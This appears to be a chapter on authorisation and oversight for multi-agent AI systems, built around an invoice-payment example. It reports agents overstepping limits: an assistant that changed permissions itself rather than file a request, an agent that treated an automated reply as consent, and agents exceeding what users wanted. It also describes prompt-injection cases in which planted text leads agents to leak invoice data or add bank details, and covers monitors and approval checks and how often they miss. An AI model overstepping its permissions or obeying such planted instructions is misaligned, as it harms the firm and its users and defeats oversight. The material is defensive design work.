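Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. This is why the tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift were so useful to the intruder. Several measures make a stolen copy less useful.

Audience restriction makes a token valid at only one service. Suppose the Payment agent also used a currency-conversion tool, and an attacker broke into that tool's server. The attacker could collect the tokens that agents had sent there but could not use them at the payment gateway, which would reject tokens issued for other services.

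A sender-constrained token works only for the program that holds a particular private key. Under the DPoP standard, the program signs a small proof with that key for each request. Mutual TLS instead ties the token to the certificate the program uses for its encrypted connection. A thief who finds T-0093 in a log cannot use it without the Payment agent's key.

The gateway still has to verify that the key belongs to the Payment agent, and workload identity makes this possible. In a system based on SPIFFE, software on the firm's machines verifies which program is running, gives it a cryptographic identity and replaces the keys automatically. Everything else depends on this step. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) confirmed this in a test where an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could also use the victim's stolen token. If a component runs on a vendor's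 servers, the firm has to rely on the vendor to protect that identity.

An eavesdropper might instead copy a whole signed request and send it again. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes that each proof cover the tool, its arguments and the time, which would leave a captured proof usable for about 60 seconds. A replay within that time is acceptable if it only reads a file again. For payments and other irreversible actions, the draft standard requires the receiving service to record which proofs it has accepted. The gateway must also record the token's ID, because the Payment agent could sign a fresh proof with the same token and submit a second payment draft.

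A short expiry time limits the damage if the other measures fail. Ten minutes is long enough for the Payment agent to retry after a network fault, and a token found in last week's backup will already have expired.

A misled Payment agent still has the right key and connects to the right service, so only the limits on the permitted action restrain it, and none of these measures do.

### Narrowing a token without contacting the issuer

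Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions without asking the issuer. Macaroons, which date from 2014, use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and a token identifier, and each holder can add a restriction *c*:

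*s₀* = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, *c₁*)

*s₂* = HMAC(*s₁*, *c₂*)

If *c₁* is "at most €50,000" and *c₂* is "at most €4,200", the Planner passes on both restrictions but only the last code, *s₂*. The Payment agent can use *s₂* to add a third restriction, but it cannot remove the second, because that would require *s₁*, which cannot be worked out from *s₂*. The receiving service has *K*, so it can recompute the codes and then check every restriction.

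Macaroons are awkward to use between companies because, as IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) points out, every service that verifies them holds the key that creates them. If vendor C's platform could check the firm's macaroons, it could also forge them. Giving each service a different key would limit it to forging macaroons that only it accepts. Biscuit avoids the problem with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the private key's holder can make. However, Biscuit expresses its restrictions in a form of Datalog, a logic language, so every verifier needs software to evaluate them.

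Niyikiza proposes a token format based on JSON Web Tokens, which OAuth systems already use widely. In this format, a derived token may permit only calls that its parent permits. Progent applies the same rule to automatic policy updates.

The format has a small set of restriction types, such as an exact value, a range or a list, so software can check this rule from the tokens alone. The receiving service checks each handover in the chain back to the original issuer, whose public key it already has. A derived token cannot expire later than its parent, and the issuer sets how many times holders may delegate.

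If a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, the service must refuse arguments that the token does not mention. A planted instruction to add a bank account number to the draft would therefore fail, even if nobody had thought to prohibit it.

Each derived token also contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its parent. Suppose the Planner had separate grants for the Irish and German subsidiaries, both covering supplier S-1182. Without the hash, someone could present a token derived from the Irish grant as though it came from the German one, so the payment would count against the wrong subsidiary's limit.

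A reviewer named Neil objected on the mailing list of the IETF, which standardises OAuth, that deriving a new token leaves its parent tokens valid. He asked what prevents the last agent in a chain from sending a parent token back to the agent that derived the next token from it. The last agent can't use the parent token at the gateway because it lacks that token's private key. But the agent that receives it does have the key and might be misled into using the token. Agents should therefore never treat a token that arrives in a message as a reason to act.

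As with Progent's updates, an agent in the middle can narrow a token to suit an attacker, for example by limiting the permitted suppliers to one accomplice. In the invoice system, the token service prevents this by requiring a matched invoice.

For the invoice firm, token exchange is the better choice. The delay is small compared with a model's response time, and the token service can keep the running total. Holder-derived tokens are more useful for agents that make many rapid calls or have an unreliable connection. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which develops an implementation of his format. The rules for comparing restrictions were still being checked when he published the June draft.

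### Revoking authority down the chain

Suppose vendor B reports an intrusion at 09:17. The firm revokes the day's grant, G-1007, and the gateway then refuses every token derived from it. The Payment agent's token for S-1182 stops working immediately, although it had seven minutes left. Tokens from other grants keep working.

This works only if the gateway checks for revocation on each request. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time would keep accepting the token until 09:24. Niyikiza's draft does not cover revoking individual tokens, because a service that works offline cannot know what the firm has revoked since it last connected. He recommends short token lifetimes instead. Sweeney's July 2026 draft uses an online approach, combining existing mechanisms to pass revocations down the chain in real time.

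Revocation does not undo earlier actions, so the firm also has to find every draft that came from G-1007 and hold it before the Approver releases any money. The parent field makes those drafts easy to find in the log.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

MCP governs the connection between an agent and a tool server. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. This figure comes from the protocol's creator and counts downloads, not users, but MCP's authorisation rules clearly affect many systems.

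The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (revision of 28 July 2026) are optional. *Authorization* recommends that tool servers that use authorisation over the web follow OAuth 2.1. Servers on the same machine as the agent should instead take their credentials from the local environment, so the firm has to protect that environment itself.

The strictest requirements limit where a token is valid. An agent must name the tool server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The companion page, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also forbids a server from forwarding the agent's token to another service. To get data from that service, the server needs a separate token. A forwarded token would have to work at both services, so anyone who broke into the tool server could use it at the other one. The firm's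 gateway follows the same principle and uses its own credential at the accounting platform.

The rules on how much a token permits are looser. When an agent needs more permission, the server should reply with the scopes the operation requires. The agent then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. The agent's permissions can therefore only accumulate over a long task, the reverse of attenuation. The invoice firm should start each invoice with a new token and refuse requests for additional scopes.

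*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes in the July revision, none of which introduces a fundamentally new concept. For example, an agent must now check which authorisation server a response came from, if the response includes that information. This helps prevent a malicious server from obtaining a code or token that belongs to another server.

MCP leaves the deployer to decide what each scope means and how the authorisation server grants it. It also does not define how one agent can pass only part of its authority to another. Many deployers have not applied even the basic rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers tested in the study had at least one authentication flaw.

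### What Agent2Agent leaves open

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers handovers between agents, such as the Planner's request to the Payment agent. Version 1.0.0 came out in March 2026, followed by a minor update in May. According to AGNTCY's analysis, every agent must check whether the caller may perform each operation on a task, but the agent's owner decides the rules. An agent can publish a signed card that describes its skills and the scopes each skill needs. The signature lets the caller confirm which domain the card came from, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe to use.

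The new version also lets an agent pause a task and request authorisation. If the Payment agent pauses, the Planner can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches somebody who can decide. But A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The specification's working draft warns agents not to assume that a credential they obtain this way covers later messages in the same task. Unless the deployer defines the permission's limits, two vendors' agents may interpret the same approval differently.

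A2A also has no field for naming the requested operation. An MCP request includes the name of a tool, so a gateway can check that name against a list. The Planner's A2A message might contain only the sentence "Please handle the payment for INV-2093", which the Payment agent has to interpret. A gateway between them has no named operation to check until the Payment agent calls a tool.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the skill, actions and resources it expects to use, so that the receiving agent could refuse anything else. The declaration must only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a misled Planner could declare authority it does not have. Nobody has registered this extension, and AGNTCY promotes it partly as a complement to its own identity software. Meanwhile, the invoice firm can get the same benefit by having the Planner fill in a fixed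 form instead of writing a message.

Work that crosses company boundaries adds a registration problem. If five of the firm's agents each called services at four partners, somebody might have to register 20 identities and manage 20 secrets. A draft OAuth standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, lets each agent use a web address as its identity and publish its public keys there. The partner's server reads the keys from that address, so the companies don't need a shared secret. MCP already recommends this method, and AGNTCY expects it to help with A2A as well.

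### "Delegation Without Trust"

Dantuluri and Sundi ask how well these mechanisms contain an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. Such an agent should still be unable to exceed the authority that somebody delegated to it. They set out eight requirements and rate nine standards against them, with these results:

| Requirement | Standards rated as fully able to meet it | MCP's default coverage |
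|---|---|---|
| Trace every agent's authority to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partial |
| Only ever narrow authority when delegating | Macaroons, Biscuit | None |
| Tie each credential to one program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partial |
| Issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE | Full |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | SPIFFE | Partial |
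| Revoke authority promptly at every enforcement point | None | Partial |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | None | None |
| Make decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | Partial |

The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. In the paper's comparison of standards, MCP has no coverage for replacing keys or revoking authority and partial coverage for records, which contradicts the last column here. The full rating for short-lived credentials is also generous, because MCP only recommends them. But the main result, that no single standard meets all eight requirements, does not depend on these cells.

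Dantuluri and Sundi also compared MCP with three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the requirements by default. The comparison is uneven because they ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so developers have to add these controls themselves.

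The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover, ties the token to the receiving agent's identity and checks every tool call. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, although a broker on a separate machine would add network delay.

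One test measured the reach of a compromised sub-agent across 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on one broad bearer token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could take only the actions in the task it had received, an average of 1.5.

These two numbers mostly reflect how the test was set up. The first is the size of the environment and the second is the average size of the tasks, so a larger environment would have produced a larger reduction. Dantuluri and Sundi say the size of the reduction matters less than the fact that the sub-agent's reach no longer grows with the system. That would also hold in a real system if the broker handled every call and somebody defined each task narrowly. The experiment did not use a model, and the researchers had not yet connected the broker to any of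 the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, LLM Shield, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test.

A correctly scoped token can still permit harm. If a fraudulent supplier has a genuine purchase order and sends a matching invoice for goods it never delivered, the Payment agent's token will permit the draft. A token that allows any amount up to €4,200 also permits a draft for €420, so the gateway requires the exact figure. Niyikiza's draft lists this kind of misuse among the threats it does not prevent, and recommends rate limits on calls, audit logs and monitoring of the agent's behaviour.

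### Drafts without a standard

Several more proposals on agents' authority appeared at the IETF in the summer of 2026. Kasselman (2026), in *AI-Auth*, uses OAuth 2.0 as the framework for delegation. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, defines a web header that carries the whole delegation chain, and has the receiving service check every link instead of only the last. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026) deals with agents that create other agents, and notes that no current standard defines how a service can verify that the new agent is legitimate and has not gained extra permissions.

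The proposals overlap, and some may merge. The *Agent Delegation Chain* draft, for instance, is meant to converge with Niyikiza's. But anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each one expires after six months unless its author renews it. Liu and colleagues' draft, whose contributors come from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, handles only linear chains. It does not cover two agents delegating to the same third agent, which is common when an orchestrator splits a task and combines the results.

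A deployer that builds delegation tokens now should expect to change their format later. The invoice firm can limit that work by making its own token service and gateway the only components that depend on the format, so that vendors' components carry the tokens without having to interpret them.

NIST is also at an early stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle agents acting on a person's behalf, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's four contributors, reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a talk due on 10 November. In the talk, Galluzzo plans to explain how the responses have shaped the planned demonstration project.

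The project would end with a practice guide, based on an example that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercial products. NIST intends to begin with agents inside one enterprise, so the first guide may not cover handovers between companies.

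## Approval by a second model or by a person

A valid token does not show that the €4,200 payment is correct. In the example invoice system, the Checker (vendor D's model) and then the human Approver must also check the payment before any money leaves. Applying both checks to every action would slow the work and tire out the Approver, so the firm has to decide which actions need them.

### Which actions need approval

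*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The deployer should also consider how often an action occurs, because frequent reviews cost more and tend to get less attention, and because an attacker can repeat a small theft many times.

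For payments, the firm can estimate the amount above which a person's individual review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the share of payments that are bad, *q* the share of bad payments the Approver catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Reviewing a payment of amount *L* is worthwhile if:

*q* · *p* · *L* > *c*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, the Approver catches three quarters of those, and a review takes 30 seconds of an employee who costs €30 an hour. Each review then costs €0.25, and the break-even amount is 0.25 / (0.75 × 0.001), or about €333. The firm might round this down to €300 and let the Approver release smaller payments together, as one list a day. Its full set of thresholds could look like this:

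| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Largest loss | Times a month | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | Nothing to undo | A leak of the order | 400 | None |
| Draft a payment | Yes, until someone releases it | None by itself | 200 | The Checker |
| Release a payment of up to €300 | Rarely | €300 per supplier each month | 80 | The Checker, then the Approver for the day's list |
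| Release a payment of €300 to €10,000 | Rarely | €10,000 | 85 | The Checker, then the Approver |
| Release a larger payment, or the first one to a changed account | Rarely | The whole payment | 35 | The Checker, the Approver and a second person |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | Every payment until someone notices | 30 | A person, who phones the supplier |

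A forger who learned of the €300 threshold could split a €4,200 fraud into 15 invoices of €280. The firm should therefore apply the threshold to the total each supplier receives in a month, so that the second invoice goes to individual review.

A model's approval would add little to a change of bank details, because confirming the change requires a phone call that no model in the system can make.

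### Whether a second vendor's model is an independent check

Suppose the Checker misses 10% of bad drafts, and the firm adds a second checker, from a new vendor, that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of bad drafts. But the drafts that get past the first checker may be hard for any model. If the second checker misses 60% of those, then 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, of all bad drafts get through. Out of 500 bad drafts, the firm would pay 30 instead of 5.

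*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. The study used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

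This 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong. The 60% in the payment example, which is the kind of figure the firm needs, is how often one model is wrong when the other is. The agreement rate still matters when a checker works out its own answer and compares, because it will approve any mistake it shares. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

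Choosing a different vendor did less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even if their companies and designs differed. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they almost always chose the same wrong answer, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

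Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs of responses. These models come from three vendors, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Yet the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m* and an error correlation of ρ, the share of bad drafts that both miss is:

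*m*² + ρ · *m* · (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 10% and ρ = 0.56, this comes to 6.0%, the same as the pessimistic figure in the payment example.

A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, including when the language models came from each vendor's higher tier. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) studied 18 models from six families and linked stronger dependence between models to judges endorsing outputs too readily.

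Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, and both made the same number of errors, each would repeat 28–34% of the other's errors. Two checkers that each miss 10% of problems would then both miss about 3% of them.

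The firm can't assume either 3% or 6%, because neither study involved payments. It can collect 100 drafts it knows are bad and count how many both checkers miss. If the checkers' errors were independent, both would miss the same draft about once.

Pairing a strong model with a much weaker one gives more independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small downloadable ones, which were right 66% of the time. On those figures, a strong judge and a weak one would both err on about 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges. But the weak judge would be wrong about a third of the time, so it would hold up many good payments.

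A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when the vote was wrong, it was usually because the wrong models agreed with one another and outvoted those that were right. If the firm uses several checkers, a single objection should therefore be enough to hold a payment, even though this will cause more false alarms.

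### What the approver has to see

Giving the approver better evidence may help more than adding another model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that approve a coding agent's commands. In its example, a standard clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because each project's settings file determines what the command does. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

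Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives the approving model a short report of what the command did, and undoes the changes if the model refuses. On 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. On a second set of tasks, with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The researchers built the second set themselves, and it tests the specific weakness Caper addresses, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

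Nobody can rehearse a bank transfer this way, because the sandbox can undo only changes made inside it. But a draft payment can serve a similar purpose. The firm should show the Checker and the Approver the finished draft, with the account number from the supplier's record, instead of the Planner's description of it.

A person asked to approve an action also needs to see the history behind it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break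 the user's instruction.

The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, with the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
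| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its sources | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and neither was better at helping people catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and reviewers don't expect them.

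*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. On the invoice firm's screen, this would distinguish a draft from a release.

### Binding an approval to one action

Approval is of little use if the agent can use it for a different action or produce it without a person. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala in Biometric Update, describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request.

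Vuppala explains the remedy through a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a customer's usage dashboard. The process has two approvals:

1. The software identifies Emily's account and the exact dashboard, and confirms that she may request access to it.
2. The assistant shows her what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
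3. The request system accepts that confirmation once, and it expires if the assistant doesn't use it. Another dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.
4. A designated approver decides whether Emily gets access. A separate program, whose credentials the assistant never sees, then makes the change using the values in the record, not anything the assistant tells it.

The program that makes the change first checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the assistant tries to grant access directly, the dashboard application rejects the request.

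For risky actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a cryptographic key kept on a person's device) or a biometric check that a live person is present. A biometrics publication has an interest in promoting biometric checks, but the passkey meets the same need.

Approval of the €4,200 payment could work similarly. The Approver's screen shows the supplier, account number, amount, invoice and purchase order, with links to the original documents. When the Approver taps a passkey, the firm's release program stores a fingerprint of those values. The approval works once and expires after 30 minutes. If any value changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Approver has to review the payment again. For the daily list of small payments, the fingerprint covers the whole list, so nobody can add a payment after approval.

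An automated reply, like the one GPT-6 Astra treated as consent in AISI's simulation, could not complete this step because a person has to tap the key.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

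Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous command. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user would.

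Claude Code's users behave differently when the decision is larger, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that the invoice firm should ask the Approver about whole payments rather than each step of preparing them.

Some people switch off constant prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that users may keep approving actions because of tiredness or delivery pressure rather than trust, so vendors should not assume they want broader permissions.

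Asking people to approve fewer actions does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the 18 scripted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For another group, a model handled routine actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

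A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, rather than deciding in advance with "allow" or "never", and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those actions were mild enough that people may have welcomed them, and Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random. Still, the model's referrals stopped fewer than six in ten of the excessive actions, because the user still made the decision. The prompts did not recommend a decision, so a system that refers an action to a person should probably explain what is wrong with it.

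### Claude Code's automated approver

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code is an alternative to constant permission prompts. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading a file. A classifier, itself a Claude model, judges everything else in two stages. The first is quick and tends to block when in doubt, and the second is slower and reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward a bad decision, or the tools' results, which could contain planted instructions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

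In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Because that last sample is so small, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

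Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, far more than the testers themselves blocked. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have reduced the share that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. A tired person is a poor second check, even though people and models might be expected to make different mistakes.

Anthropic benefits from these results because it sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets customers run Claude Code for longer. However, it is open about the limits and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

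When Claude Code delegates a task to a sub-agent, auto mode also checks the task, because the sub-agent would otherwise treat the instruction as coming from the user. A deployer that passes work to another vendor's agent has to supply this check itself.

### Whether a person must always be involved

Human review appears to be declining. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* reports a survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US. A quarter of their organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The survey comes from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access, and JumpCloud's co-founder wrote the article. The article doesn't explain the fall, but some organisations may have replaced people with automated checks, and others may have dropped the requirement.

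Two US officials disagreed about whether a human must always be in the loop at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that one must, and that his agency was taking this approach. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

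Under Phogat's rule, a person is accountable for each decision and has a chance to stop it. But if that person must approve every step, Anthropic's experiment suggests that they will soon miss nearly everything. Rojas's approach suits actions that someone can reverse after reading the report. With a bank transfer, the money may be gone by the time the report arrives, so restricted privileges would have to prevent the transfer or a person would have to approve it first.

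Staffing also depends heavily on what the person has to approve. If each of the invoice firm's 200 monthly invoices took 12 steps and the Approver spent 30 seconds reviewing each step, the reviews would take 20 hours a month. Under the firm's thresholds, the Approver reviews 120 payments individually, which takes one hour a month, and releases the other 80 from the daily lists.

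## Testing whether the boundaries hold

In the invoice system's role table, the Reader has one permission, to read mail. An attacker who takes over the Reader could still do more than that, because other components act on the messages it sends. To find out how much more, the firm has to trace the messages between components as well as the permissions, then test the answer by attacking its own system.

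### Permission and authority

A component can cause more than its permission table shows. In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) distinguishes permission, which is what somebody may do, from authority, which is what they can cause. For example, a caller may have permission to call a service but not to write to a database. If the service updates the database in response to the call, the caller has the authority to make that update.

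*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) describes how a user can learn what is in a file without having permission to read it. In its example, Charlie can read a private file and shares a mailbox file with Baker. Baker asks Charlie to copy the private file into the mailbox and then reads the copy. A table of permissions would not show that Baker can learn the private file's contents, because he never gets permission to read the original.

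Bishop and Snyder represent users and files as points in a graph and read and write permissions as links. They prove that, for the four kinds of transfer they consider, information can move from one point to another only along a direct read link or a path where some user can pass it along at each step. Two files in a row block the path, because a file cannot copy itself. A program can check for such a path in time proportional to the size of the graph.

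Their result is about who can learn information. A component that uses a language model can also follow instructions in the text it reads, so a similar path can carry commands.

### The reach of a compromised Reader

To calculate a component's reach, the firm can draw an arrow from component *c* to component *d* if *c* can send *d* a message, or write something *d* reads, that *d* might follow as an instruction. Let *P*(*d*) be the set of actions that *d* has permission to take. Then:

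Reach(*c*) = the union of *P*(*d*) over *c* itself and every component *d* that a chain of arrows leads to from *c*

With the shared key, the Reader reaches all eight actions without sending a message, because it has permission for all of them.

Suppose the firm divides the roles but lets components write to one another in free text. The Reader sends the Planner a summary of each invoice, and the Planner might follow an instruction planted in it. The Planner directs the Records agent, the Payment agent and the Checker. The Reader can therefore cause four actions, directly or through the Planner: reading mail, reading a supplier's record, reading a purchase order and drafting a payment. It can't cause the other four because no model has permission to take them.

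If the Reader can send only typed fields, no arrow leaves it, and it can reach only the one action it has permission for. It can still affect the values in a draft. For example, if it has seen details of an open purchase order in the mailbox, it could report a matching invoice that nobody sent.

The same calculation for all five components gives these numbers of actions:

| Component | Permissions in the role table | Reach with the shared key | Reach with roles and free text | Reach with roles and typed fields |
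|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Planner | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Records agent | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Payment agent | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Checker | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

With free text, every component has the same reach, because each one replies to the Planner and could mislead it. With typed fields, the Planner still reaches four actions despite having no permissions, because its job is to give instructions. It therefore needs the closest testing. The figures apply only when agent discovery is off on vendor C's platform. They also exclude actions taken by people, such as an Approver releasing a payment after a bad draft misled them.

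A graph can also overstate what a component can reach. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object to analysis that considers only who has access to what, because it had led others to mistaken proofs that capability systems could not enforce policies such as revocation. In the invoice system, the matching program sits between the Reader and the draft payment. If the firm drew the program as an ordinary arrow, the graph would omit the purchase-order check.

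### When no procedure can give the answer

Five components with fixed permissions are easy to check by hand. Checking becomes much harder if components can create other components or grant permissions, because the permission graph then changes while the system runs.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a protection system as a table of rights and a set of commands that change it. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and files. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues then asked whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell of the table that did not already contain it.

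No general procedure can determine, for every system, whether a chosen right can leak. The proof uses the permission table to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the user has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and state. The commands carry out the machine's moves, creating a new user whenever the machine needs another cell. The chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no program can determine for every machine whether that will happen.

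The theorem still allows proofs that particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues showed that a procedure for deciding safety exists if each command makes only one change, although they considered such systems unrealistic. One also exists if no command can create users or files, but it may take impractically long. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, neither of them in the main proof. One was in a proof about the single-change case, and the other was in a mapping between two versions of the safety question.

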